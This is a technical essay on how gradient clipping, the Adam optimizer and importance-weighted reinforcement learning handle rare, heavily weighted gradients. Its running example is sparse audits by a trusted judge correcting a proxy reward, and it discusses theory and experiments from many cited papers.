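Clipping each example's gradient is standard in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single example. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, found that larger batches reduce the noise in this method but not the bias from clipping. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, point out that clipped gradients from the same class still add up in proportion to how common the class is.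 In an experiment on synthetic data, they clipped every example's gradient to length 1 and added privacy noise. Plain gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy on the most common class, which had 1,024 examples, and 0% on the classes with 128 examples each. The large amount of noise also contributed to this result, and gradient descent learns rare classes slowly even without clipping. Audited episodes are like a rare class because they need extra weight to offset the more common episodes, and clipping each episode removes that weight.

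*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) nevertheless recommends clipping each sample when gradient noise is heavy-tailed. For programs that build a large batch from smaller ones, it suggests clipping each small batch as an alternative that needs less computation. With audit weights, that choice could change the direction in which the model moves. Clipping each of sixteen 16-episode batches before averaging gives an average push of −0.277, whereas clipping the full batch of 256 episodes once gives +0.413.

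The order of clipping and weighting matters too. If a program clips the correction first and then multiplies it by 100, the average in the example stays at +0.5, because the unweighted correction has length 1 and is too short to be clipped. In general, this order gives the same average as auditing every episode and applying the same clip to each gradient. But an audited update can still be as long as λ/q, so this order offers little protection against the audit weight.

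### Twelve million logged impressions

Recommendation systems produce large weights much as audits do. The system records each impression, meaning one display of one item to a user, along with the probability of choosing that item. To estimate how users would respond under a different display rule, an analyst can weight each impression by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the original one.

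*Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) used such a log to test whether a clipping threshold that helps in a short run still helps in a longer one. The log, from the Open Bandit Dataset, holds 12,357,200 impressions of 80 items. The logging system used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more promising it looks. The task was to predict clicks under a rule that shows all 80 items equally often, so an impression with original probability μ received a weight of (1/80)/μ. The largest weight was 12,500, for an item with a one in a million chance of being shown. The effective sample size was 0.16% of the log, or about 20,000 equally weighted impressions. At the best-fitting parameters, the longest 0.1% of gradients accounted for 99.6% of the average squared length.

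Their model consisted of 36 predicted click rates, one for each combination of display position and item category, and they trained it on squared error. They clipped the weighted gradients and left the importance weights intact, although truncating the weights is a classical remedy. Each run output the average of the parameters over all its steps, which smooths out much of the noise.

To keep the comparison fair, they first chose a learning rate for unclipped training on 128 runs and used it for every method. They then compared ten finite thresholds and no clipping on 256 further runs, and picked λ = 5 because it had the lowest error after 2,097,152 steps. With that threshold fixed, they ran clipped and unclipped training 512 times each, using the same sampled impressions for both each time. They ran the final test on 1,374,327 impressions from a separate log, not used in any tuning, in which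 the system had picked items at random. Their error measure was the 95th percentile across runs of the loss in excess of that achieved by the best possible 36 numbers, so it describes an unlucky run.

At 2.1 million steps, the horizon used to choose the clipping threshold, the error with clipping was 0.63 times the error without it, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.65. At 4.2 million steps the ratio was 0.79. From about 8.4 million steps on, clipping was reliably worse, and at 33.6 million steps the ratio was 1.89, with an interval of 1.81 to 1.95.

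The early advantage probably came from removing luck from which impressions a run includes. In 2.1 million random draws, any given impression has about a one in six chance of being drawn, so a run may or may not include a particular click with a weight in the thousands. One such click can change a predicted click rate substantially.

The later disadvantage arose because clipping shifts the point to which training converges. Consider a category where every impression has a weight of 100 and 0.5% of impressions lead to a click. When the prediction is correct, at 0.005, an impression without a click pushes it down with a gradient of 100 · 0.005 = 0.5, and a click pushes it up with a gradient of 99.5. Without clipping, these balance on average. A threshold of 5 leaves the 0.5 unchanged but cuts the 99.5 to 5, so the prediction falls until the gradients balance again, at about 0.00025, a twentieth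 of the true rate. Most impressions in the real log had weights much smaller than 100, so the distortion was milder. But the error of unclipped training keeps shrinking as the run gets longer, while the error of clipped training levels off at the amount this distortion causes.

Suvorikova and colleagues tuned the shared learning rate without clipping, which may have understated clipping's early benefit. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the eventual loss, because lowering it does not move the point where the clipped pushes balance. They also compared all the thresholds at 4.2 million steps, where λ = 10 did best, with a ratio of 0.67. Much smaller thresholds were substantially worse than no clipping, and very large ones made no difference. The best threshold was 5 at the shorter horizon and 10 at the longer one, which fits the idea that thresholds should grow with the length of the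 run. The evidence is weak, though, because they picked the 5 on the training log and measured the 10 on the test log.

### Where a clipped model settles

Suvorikova and colleagues solved a one-parameter case exactly, and it translates directly into audits. Let the true loss be ½x², with its optimum at 0, and let the proxy's gradient be x − 1, so that the proxy alone would take the model to 1. The correction is +1 with a weight of 100. The gradient is then x − 1 at an unaudited step and x + 99 at an audited one, and its average is x, which is correct. For a fixed threshold λ between 1 and 99, the clipped model converges to

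x = 1 − λ/99

With λ = 5 the model settles at 0.95, very close to the proxy's optimum, and with λ = 50 it settles about halfway. The result holds for learning rates that decrease slowly enough for the model to travel any distance but fast enough for the noise to die out. Averaging the parameters over the run gives the same limit.

Koloskova and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that no fixed threshold can avoid such a bias if all one knows about the noise is that its variance is at most σ². They proved that clipped training can bring the length of the true gradient down to about

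min{σ, σ²/λ}

and that for some problems it can do no better. Their upper bound has three further terms, which go to zero with small learning rates and long training, but neither affects this one. The hard cases in their proof involve rare events: the loss is ½(x + a)² with a small probability and ½x² otherwise. They also ran clipped training on logistic regression and on a quadratic loss with asymmetric noise. Without clipping, smaller learning rates led to smaller gradients, and with clipping they did not.

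For a correction of length 1 at q = 0.01, σ is about 10. At λ = 1, the true gradient is therefore only guaranteed to shrink to a length of about 10, which is no help when it is never longer than 1. The bias vanishes once λ exceeds the longest gradient that can occur. If unweighted gradients have length at most G, this requires λ to be at least G/q, and clipping then no longer affects the audits.

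Without noise, clipping changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the model still reaches the optimum, though it may take much longer. On the loss ½x² with η = 0.05, ordinary gradient descent needs 90 steps to get from x = 100 to x = 1. With clipping at λ = 1, it needs 1,980 steps because each step covers at most 0.05.

### Bias and bad luck over a whole run

Whether the bias matters depends on how it compares with the noise that clipping removes. Suvorikova and colleagues bounded how far the average gradient over N steps can stray from the true average. Let σ_p be the p-th root of the average p-th power of the noise's length, let δ be the acceptable probability of failure, and let ℓ = log(4/δ). For p above 2, the deviation without clipping is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

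C σ₂ √(ℓ/N) + C′ σ_p δ^(−1/p) / N^(1−1/p)

where C and C′ are constants. The first part is what normally distributed noise would give, and they call it the Gaussian term. The second part accounts for rare events, when a single enormous gradient spoils the average. With clipping, the bound becomes

C σ₂ √(ℓ/N) + C λℓ/N + M^p/λ^(p−1)

where M is defined like σ_p but for the whole gradient, since a program can't clip the noise separately from the signal. The middle term limits the damage from the largest steps that clipping still allows, and the last term is the bias.

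Clipping changes a gradient only if |g| exceeds λ, and the change is |g| − λ, which is less than |g|. Since |g|/λ is above 1 in that case, |g| is at most |g| · (|g|/λ)^(p−1), and averaging this gives the bias bound M^p/λ^(p−1).

Raising λ reduces the bias but allows larger steps. Suvorikova and colleagues balance the two with λ = M(N/ℓ)^(1/p), which makes both of order M(ℓ/N)^(1−1/p). The Gaussian term is unchanged, but the dependence on δ improves from a power of 1/δ to a power of log(1/δ). At p = 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, the factor is about 32 without clipping and 8 with it. At a failure probability of 1%, it is 3.2 without clipping and 3.8 with it, so clipping gains nothing there, especially since M can be larger than σ_p.

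Clipping helps more if only the variance is known to be finite. The two parts of the unclipped bound then merge into σ₂/√(Nδ), and clipping replaces the factor 1/√δ with √ℓ. At δ = 0.01, this reduces the factor from 10 to 2.4. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that a single run of ordinary averaging cannot avoid the 1/√δ factor. In their example, an outlier occurs with probability δ/(4N) per step, so most runs contain none. In auditing, this would correspond to an audit rate so low that the developer expects far less than one audit in the whole run. Suvorikova and colleagues note that running several independent copies and combining the results robustly may also improve the factor.

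### Counting audits

Their condition for ignoring rare events is easy to apply to a constant audit rate. If unweighted gradients have length about 1, then σ₂ is about q^(−1/2) and σ₄ is about q^(−3/4). At p = 4 and leaving out constants, the rare-event term is no larger than the Gaussian term when

q^(−3/4) δ^(−1/4) N^(−3/4) ≤ q^(−1/2) ℓ^(1/2) N^(−1/2)

Taking the fourth power of both sides and rearranging gives

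Nq ≥ 1/(δ log²(4/δ))

The left-hand side is the expected number of audits. The audit rate appears nowhere else, so a judge who checks episodes more rarely needs a longer run but not more audits. The required number is about 3 for δ = 0.01, 15 for δ = 0.001 and 4,300 for δ = 10⁻⁶, each multiplied by an unknown constant. At q = 0.01, 15 audits take 1,500 episodes.

The figure for one in a million is too pessimistic, because the calculation uses only the fourth moment and ignores the fact that no weighted gradient is longer than 1/q. Setting λ = 1/q in the bound for clipped training takes this into account. Clipping then changes nothing, the bias is zero, and the bound applies to unclipped training:

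C √(ℓ/(Nq)) + C ℓ/(Nq)

The Gaussian term is larger once Nq exceeds log(4/δ), up to a constant, which is 6 audits for δ = 0.01 and 15 for δ = 10⁻⁶. The balanced threshold reaches 1/q at exactly that point. For a run with dozens or hundreds of audits, the threshold from this theory is therefore so high that it never clips an audit.

This conclusion depends on a suitable learning rate. Suvorikova and colleagues' bounds on the final loss assume a convex loss, parameters confined to a bounded region, and a learning rate of R/(G₂√N), where R is the initial distance to the optimum and G₂ is the root-mean-square length of the gradient. With audit weights, G₂ is about 1/√q, so one audit moves the model by about R/√(Nq). In a run with 100 audits, each may move the model a tenth of the initial distance. If a developer keeps a learning rate suited to unweighted gradients, the bounds don't apply, and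 clipping may be the only thing preventing the divergence described earlier.

When some gradients are unbounded, a threshold λ that grows with the number of steps N can keep the bias below the noise. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that λ = N^β works for any β between 1/(2(p − 1)) and 1/2. At p = 4, this allows thresholds between N^(1/6) and N^(1/2), or between 10 and 1,000 for a million steps. At p = 2, no β satisfies this condition. The proof covers linear problems and an idealized program that clips only the noise, so ordinary clipping would need a separate analysis.

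*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) also ties the threshold to the tail of the noise and the number of training steps, as well as to the failure probability. With this clipping, the paper's bound no longer needs two of the conditions it needs for unclipped training, including a limit on the learning rate, but the guarantee is weaker where the gradient's norm exceeds the threshold. The theory in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* also requires growing thresholds, but its experiments on real data suggest that a constant threshold may do better. The paper leaves open whether a constant threshold can achieve the optimal rate. Developers usually have to guess the noise moments that such rules require, but with audits they know the largest weight because they set q.

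### When clipping large gradients helps

Clipping is usually justified by its effect on single runs. *Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise via Accelerated Gradient Clipping* (2020) points out that training can take hours or days, so a good average result is not enough and each run should succeed with high probability. In its simple tests, heavy-tailed noise made unclipped training oscillate widely, while clipped training stayed fairly steady and converged just as fast. The click-prediction experiment showed the same benefit in its shorter runs.

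Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, worked out a test for when clipping speeds up training on linear regression. Let μ be the length of the average gradient after clipping as a fraction of its length before, and let ν be the corresponding fraction for the average squared length. If the developer raises the learning rate to make up for the shorter average, clipping helps exactly when some threshold gives

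μ²/ν > 1

A threshold that keeps 80% of the average gradient and 30% of the squared length passes, since 0.8²/0.3 is about 2.1. Marshall and colleagues proved that no threshold passes when both the data and the label noise are Gaussian. If most labels are exact and a few are wrong by a large fixed amount in either direction, some threshold passes once the model is close enough to the optimum. In simulations with such errors in 20% of labels, clipped training was faster and reached a lower loss than unclipped training.

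Suvorikova and colleagues found that clipping's effect on the long-run variance of averaged parameters also depends on the noise distribution. Clipping at any fixed threshold increases this variance when the noise is Gaussian. When the noise follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and heavy-tailed, a very low threshold reduces the variance from 3 to about 1.85, in units where the curvature is 1.

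In these favourable cases, either the noise is symmetric or clipping shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. Neither is true of audits with a proxy reward. In the example at the start of this section, clipping at λ = 1 keeps 97% of the length of the average gradient and 0.26% of the average squared length, so μ²/ν is about 360. The clipped average gradient points the wrong way, but μ²/ν depends only on lengths, so it wrongly predicts a huge improvement. If only audited episodes train the model and all their gradients are equal, the ratio is exactly 1, because clipping then has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

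Marshall and colleagues say that clipping helps because, in some noisy data, a large gradient is a sign of a bad data point. Audit weights reverse this, because the largest gradients come from the episodes that a trusted judge has checked and the small ones come from a proxy that may be wrong.

### Audit rates close to zero

When audit rates come arbitrarily close to zero, the variance of the gradient can be infinite. For some years, researchers considered infinite variance a decisive reason to clip. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) proved that clipped training still converges when the variance is infinite, and gave an example in which unclipped training with a fixed learning rate fails to converge.

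Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, argue that the standard example is misleading. In that example, training starts at the optimum of ½x² and takes one step along noise with infinite variance. The expected loss is then infinite, however small the step, although a typical run has barely moved. They therefore track the p-th power of the distance to the optimum, for a p below 2 at which the gradient still has a finite p-th moment. They use this measure to show that, for convex losses on a bounded region, unclipped training with a suitable learning rate achieves the best possible error rate, T^(−(p−1)/p) over T steps. If p is 1.5, the error falls as one over the cube root of the number of steps, which matches the rate that Ma and Wang found for weighted averages when very small selection probabilities are similarly common.

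*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) notes that this analysis assumes a finite moment for the gradient itself, a stronger condition than a finite moment for the noise. The difference matters for audits because the gradient of an unbounded quadratic loss grows with the error. In the earlier example, that growth made each audit move the model four times further from the optimum. The convex result of Fatkhullin and colleagues excludes such cases by keeping the parameters in a bounded region.

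Even then, clipping is still more reliable. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that for any method that combines its gradients with coefficients fixed in advance, which includes ordinary momentum but not clipping, the number of steps must grow as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. At p = 1.5 the power is close to 2, so making failure ten times less likely can take nearly 100 times as many steps. With clipping, the number of steps grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

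Clipping is also faster when the loss is smooth but not convex, which is closer to the case of neural networks. At p = 1.5, halving the length of the remaining gradient takes 64 times as many steps without clipping and 32 times as many with well-chosen thresholds. Those thresholds grow during training, whereas Li and colleagues used a fixed λ = 1. If there is a minimum audit rate and gradients are bounded, the variance stays finite and the audit-counting argument applies with that minimum in place of q.

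## The Adam optimizer: when rare large gradients lose to frequent small ones

Even without clipping, the optimizer can shrink the gradients of audited episodes. Adam, the usual choice for large models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The large gradient from an audited episode immediately raises that size, which reduces the audit's own effect. Once the recent size has fallen again, later proxy gradients are divided by a smaller number.

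Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter: m for the gradient g and v for its square. At each step it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects both averages during the first steps.) The numbers β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly old gradients fade. A squared gradient loses about 63% of its influence on v over 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which we can call Adam's memory. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so the memory is 1,000 steps.

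If every gradient is the same, m/√v is 1 or −1, so each step equals the learning rate in size, however large the gradient is. Multiplying all gradients by 100 doesn't change the steps, because m and √v grow by the same factor. Adam therefore cancels a constant audit weight when only audited episodes train the model, but not when proxy gradients enter the same averages.

### A gradient of 1010, once in a hundred steps

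*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple problem that Adam gets wrong. A single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1. Its gradient is 1010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise, so the average is 10.1 − 9.9 = +0.2 and the optimum is x = −1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam went to +1, the worst point available. It did the same when the large gradient came once every 101 steps instead of at random.

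Reddi and colleagues were concerned with training in which a few batches give large, informative gradients whose influence fades too quickly. They weren't thinking of audits, but their numbers match an audit rate of 1%. If the proxy's gradient is −10 at every step and the true gradient is +0.2, the correction is 10.2. An audit weight of 100 raises the correction to 1,020, so an audited step has a gradient of −10 + 1,020 = 1,010.

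Suppose no large gradient has arrived for a long time, so m = −10 and √v = 10. Then a gradient of 1010 arrives. It adds 0.1 · 1010 = 101 to m, and on its own it would make √v equal to √0.01 · 1010, which is also 101. Combined with the decayed earlier values, this gives m = 92 and √v = 101.5. The parameter moves by 0.91 learning rates, slightly less than the one learning rate it moved in the opposite direction at each ordinary step.

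| Steps since the large gradient | m | √v | Movement, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | −10 | 10 | 1.00 towards +1 |
| 0 | 92 | 101.5 | 0.91 towards −1 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 96.6 | 0.26 towards −1 |
| 50 | −9.5 | 79.2 | 0.12 towards +1 |
| 100 | −10 | 61.9 | 0.16 towards +1 |
| 300 | −10 | 24.5 | 0.41 towards +1 |

The large gradient fades from m quickly, and m is negative again by the 23rd step. It fades from √v much more slowly, which shrinks the steps from the opposing gradients for a while, but not for long enough to prevent a net movement towards +1. When the large gradient comes every 101 steps, each one contributes about 8.4 learning rates of movement towards −1, while the steady gradient of −10 contributes about 10.3 towards +1. With random timing, the gap widens to roughly 8 against 14 per hundred steps, because v falls a long way during the longer waits.

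A larger audit weight would not help. If the judge checked one episode in a thousand, the rare gradient would be 10,190, but √v would rise in proportion. The audit would still produce only about 10 learning rates of movement, against 999 steps in the opposite direction. Changing the learning rate would not change the direction either.

### What the non-convergence theorems assume

Reddi and colleagues proved that such examples exist for nearly every Adam setting used in practice. In their random version, the gradient is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so its average is δ. They showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, and any small positive δ, a large enough C makes Adam's average step point away from the optimum. The 1010 example is the case C = 101, δ = 0.02 with all gradients multiplied by ten. A larger C corresponds to rarer audits that carry more weight.

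The condition β₁ < √β₂ excludes almost nothing, since the default β₂ = 0.999 allows any β₁ below 0.9995. Adam can still fail when the learning rate or β₁ decreases over time, and another counterexample exists for any fixed ε. However, the theorems require β₂ to stay a fixed distance below 1.

The result contradicted the convergence proof in the original Adam paper. That proof assumed that the effective learning rate η/√v never rises. In Adam it rises whenever recent gradients are small, as they are between audits.

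### Choosing β₂ after the problem is known

In these theorems, an adversary picks the problem after β₁ and β₂ are fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, pointed out that developers start with the problem and then choose β₁ and β₂. They proved that, for a given class of problems, Adam converges to the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the class. The safe learning rate for gradient descent also depends on the problem, through its curvature.

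An extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the threshold as 1 minus a term proportional to (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the dataset. If one batch in a hundred carries the large gradient, n is 100 and n⁵ is ten billion, so, constants aside, the theorem requires a memory of about ten billion steps. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the power of 5 is tight, and the audit example suggests that a much shorter memory is enough.

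The useful quantity is the average number of audits within Adam's memory,

K = q/(1 − β₂)

when each batch has one episode. Suppose audited steps account for nearly all of v, as they do here, and K is fairly large. A new audit raises v by a fraction 1/K, and so raises √v by about 1/(2K). Adam therefore divides the correction by a denominator that is too large by that fraction. If the true gradient is μ and the correction is c, the average push is proportional to

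μ − c/(2K)

and it has the right sign only when K is above c/(2μ). In the 1010 example that is 10.2/0.4, or about 25 audits. At q = 0.01 the memory has to be about 2,500 steps, which means β₂ ≈ 0.9996. The default of 0.999 holds only 10 audits, so Adam would still drift the wrong way, though slowly.

The 1010 example is hard because the proxy and the correction nearly cancel. Any problem becomes hard in this way near its optimum, where μ approaches zero but c doesn't have to. Take the loss from the previous section, with a true optimum at 0, a proxy that pulls the model to 1, and a correction of +1 with a weight of 100. With β₁ = 0.9 and a small learning rate, the model settles approximately as follows.

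| β₂ | Memory in steps | Audits in memory (K) | Where the model settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | above 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |

With β₂ = 0.95, the model ends up almost exactly where the proxy alone would take it. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3 and the Llama and DeepSeek models used this value. For K well above 1, the error is about 1/(2K), so it shrinks in proportion to 1 − β₂. In the 2026 theorem, the bound on Adam's remaining error also has a term proportional to 1 − β₂ when noise remains at the optimum, and this term doesn't go away with more steps or a decreasing learning rate.

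Larger batches put more audits into the same memory. For a given β₂, K is 16 times as large with 16 episodes per batch as with one. Saving up audits before each step has a similar effect, as a later section explains. Language-model training without audits shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues reproduce results for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 or 128 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. They also pass on a rule of thumb for changing the batch size from B₁ to B₂, which is to raise β₂ to the power B₂/B₁. Going from a batch size of 1,024 to 64, for example, changes β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.997. The rule keeps the memory the same length in episodes, so it also keeps K the same if the audit rate is constant.

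A longer memory can also have drawbacks. The bound in the 2026 theorem contains a factor of 1/(1 − β₂) that slows convergence, and Zhang and colleagues cite language-model experiments in which a β₂ of 0.999 did worse than 0.95 where 0.95 already worked. None of those experiments had rare gradients a hundred times larger than the rest, so they provide little evidence about the best β₂ for audits.

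### AMSGrad and other long memories

Reddi and colleagues proposed a different repair, AMSGrad. It computes m and v as Adam does but divides by the root of the largest v so far:

v̂ ← max(v̂, v)

θ ← θ − η m/√v̂

In the 1010 example, the first large gradient raises AMSGrad's √v̂ to about 101, and it never falls back. Once v̂ stops rising, AMSGrad divides large and small gradients by the same number, which removes Adam's asymmetry. The average step is then proportional to the average gradient, +0.2, and is in the right direction. In the experiment with regular intervals, AMSGrad went to −1.

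With √v̂ at 101 or more, an average gradient of 0.2 moves the parameter by at most 0.002 learning rates per step, so it takes at least 500 steps to cover one learning rate. The maximum also never decreases, so one exceptional cluster of audits makes every later step smaller, even if gradients of that size never return.

For convex losses with bounded gradients and parameters, Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the regret per step goes to zero. The proof needs a decreasing learning rate and a decreasing β₁. AMSGrad also reached a lower training loss than Adam in what they called preliminary tests, which used small networks and two standard image datasets.

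Another option is to let the memory grow during the run. Setting β₂ = 1 − 1/t at step t makes v the plain average of all squared gradients so far, and Reddi and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for this schedule. In *Expectigrad*, Daley and Amato (2020) built an optimizer on the same idea and repeated the experiment. Their optimizer reached −1 about ten times faster than AMSGrad with the same settings, and they proved that it can't diverge on this family of problems when the gradients come at regular intervals and momentum is off.

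A plain average of squared gradients over all steps sinks towards zero while a parameter receives no gradient, and the next nonzero gradient then causes a very large step. This matters if unaudited episodes contribute nothing to the gradient. Daley and Amato avoid the problem by dividing the sum of squares by the number of nonzero gradients instead of the number of steps. √v would then measure the typical size of a weighted audit gradient, however long the wait between audits.

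### Proofs for heavy-tailed noise

Until recently, there was little theory about Adam when the gradient variance is infinite, as it can be if audit rates approach zero. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) notes that earlier results for Adam-type methods required clipping or knowing in advance how heavy the tail is, and that the good performance of adaptive methods under such noise remains largely unexplained.

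In *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Pang (2026) proved convergence for a version of Adam that uses a single v for the whole gradient and multiplies each step by a random factor that averages 1. The proof holds if the noise has a finite p-th moment for some p above 4/3. The guarantee is weak even when the variance is finite, because halving the target error multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 90. Also limiting the length of each update lowers that factor to about 11, which matches the best known rate. Pang leaves open whether plain Adam is that much slower or the bound is too loose.

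The theorem also gives a sufficient memory length. In much simplified form, for noise of standard deviation σ and a target error a, this memory grows like (σ/a)⁴, or like (σ/a)² if updates have limited length. Audit noise has σ² proportional to 1/q, so the sufficient memory is proportional to 1/q² for plain Adam and to 1/q with limited updates. The 1/q result agrees with the rule of counting audits.

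*On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) covers the usual form of Adam, with a separate v for each parameter. Its guarantee requires β₁ to fall to 0 and β₂ to rise to 1 so fast that v's memory grows faster than the number of steps taken. Under these conditions, v settles at a constant and Adam turns into ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a fixed scale for each parameter. This removes the bias against rare gradients, along with most of the adaptivity. The theorem allows infinite variance only for losses whose gradients can change more abruptly than the standard smoothness condition permits, because the proof trades the condition on the noise against the condition on smoothness. The convergence rate also gets worse as the tail gets heavier.

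Oowada and Iiduka separate noise in the underlying population from noise caused by drawing examples from a fixed dataset. The second kind always has finite moments, though they may grow as the dataset does. For example, the largest weight in any finite log of audits is finite, but a longer log may contain a larger one.

### Loss spikes

A long memory can also worsen loss spikes, which sometimes occur in large training runs with Adam. In a spike, the loss jumps and then usually recovers. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smallest trained without explosive divergence, the third had moderate instabilities, and the largest had prominent spikes. Most of these spikes passed within about a dozen steps, but for others the team had to go back to an earlier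 checkpoint and skip some batches. They propose that gradients at successive steps become correlated, after which Adam makes large updates almost unrelated to the direction of descent. They did not run a comparison with plain stochastic gradient descent, which they say would be needed to confirm that Adam causes the spikes.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces spikes to v lagging behind the gradients, and reproduces them on the loss ½θ². As the model approaches the optimum, its gradients shrink, v shrinks with them, and the effective learning rate η/√v rises. With β₁ = 0.9 and a curvature of 1, the update becomes unstable when η/√v exceeds 38. Gradients then start to grow, but if v averages over many steps, it keeps falling for some time, so the instability builds into a spike. *COPUS* (2026) describes a related lag. When the batch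 size and learning rate increase together during training, v still reflects the old gradient scale for a few steps, and the loss briefly jumps.

Audits can set up the same conditions. In the earlier table, √v falls from about 101 to 24.5 over 300 steps without an audit, which quadruples the effective learning rate for the proxy's gradients. If an audit arrives after v has decayed almost to zero, it immediately moves the parameter by (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) learning rates, which is 0.45 for β₂ = 0.95 and 3.2 for β₂ = 0.999. Over the following steps, the total movement grows to about 6 and 32 learning rates, respectively.

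Bai and colleagues found that lowering β₂ reduces spikes, but keeping rare audits in Adam's memory requires a high β₂. At q = 0.01 and one episode per batch, a developer who lowered β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 to get rid of spikes would cut the number of audits in memory from 10 to 0.2. Larger batches ease this conflict because each step includes more audits, so even a short memory can hold enough of them.

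## Reinforcement learning: equal average updates, different outcomes

Clipping and Adam change the average update, so they can change where training ends. In reinforcement learning, two methods can end in different places even if both take plain gradient steps with the same average update. The averages are guaranteed to be equal only at the model's current parameters. The model also generates its own training episodes, so an unlucky early update changes which episodes it trains on next, and therefore every later average update.

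### One response in 33,000

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) isolates this effect in a small experiment. The model writes four tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. It has 120 parameters, one for each possible next token after each possible beginning. A response that starts with 00 earns a reward of 1, a response that starts with 11 earns 0.5, and all others earn nothing. At the start, 62% of the model's responses begin with 00 and 3.6% with 11, so it already favours the best answer.

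The unweighted training runs sampled responses from the model itself. The weighted runs sampled from an altered copy that strongly prefers 11 and produces responses starting with 00 only about three times in 100,000. They multiplied each response's gradient by an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered copy. This makes the average update the same as in the unweighted runs. At the start of training, the weight is about 20,500 for a response that starts with 00 and 0.06 for one that starts with 11. All runs took 12,670 plain gradient steps at η = 0.05, without momentum or clipping, and each combination of method and batch size had 256 runs.

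Every unweighted run ended with an expected reward of at least 0.9. Over 80% of the weighted runs ended below 0.9 at a batch size of 16, and 5.5% still did at 256.

Kim and Barke attribute the failures to what each batch contains. If μ is the probability of sampling an important response, a batch of N responses contains none with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ, and a single occurrence contributes 1/(Nμ) times its average share of the gradient. With 16 responses per batch, 99.95% of the initial batches contain no response that starts with 00. When one does appear, it contributes about 2,070 times its average share.

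The settings are simple enough to calculate how often training should fail. Suppose a run with batches of 16 has not yet drawn 00. All its updates then come from responses that start with 11, which are common in the altered copy and have small weights. These updates push the model towards 11, and after about 650 of them it writes 11 as often as 00. The altered copy is a modification of the current model, so its chance of writing 00 falls too. If the model keeps drifting this way, the expected number of 00 draws in the whole run is about 0.19, compared with 6 if the model had not changed. The chance of drawing none is e^(−0.19), or 83%. With batches of 256, the expected number is about 3 and the chance of drawing none is 5%. Both probabilities agree well with the measured failure rates.

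But a single 00 draw in a batch of 16 raises the log-odds of 0 over 1 as the first token by about 20, and the model then writes 00 almost every time. The oversized update therefore helps in this experiment, and runs fail because it comes too late or not at all.

Kim and Barke kept the number of updates fixed, so their larger batches also used more responses in total. According to the same calculation, dividing the learning rate by 16 and taking 16 times as many steps would help as much as raising the batch size from 16 to 256. The outcome depends on how many important responses the program draws before the model has moved far.

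### Committing too early

Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that training can lead to different outcomes even when the updates have the same average and the same variance. They trained a policy to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimizes the variance. Both baselines gave the same average update and the same variance. All the runs they plotted with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower baseline settled on the second best.

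A low baseline makes almost every reward count as positive, so whatever action the policy tries becomes more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They tested it on a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. At three increasing learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on the action with reward 0. These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides the update by the probability of the sampled action, so a rare action causes a very large step, much as a large importance weight does. Chung and colleagues also proved that sampling from a separate distribution fixes the problem if every action keeps a large enough probability, a condition that the altered copy in Kim and Barke's experiment badly violates.

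*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures committal behaviour by how fast the probability of all other actions would vanish if the policy drew the same action forever. It suggests that baselines may help more by slowing this decline than by reducing variance.

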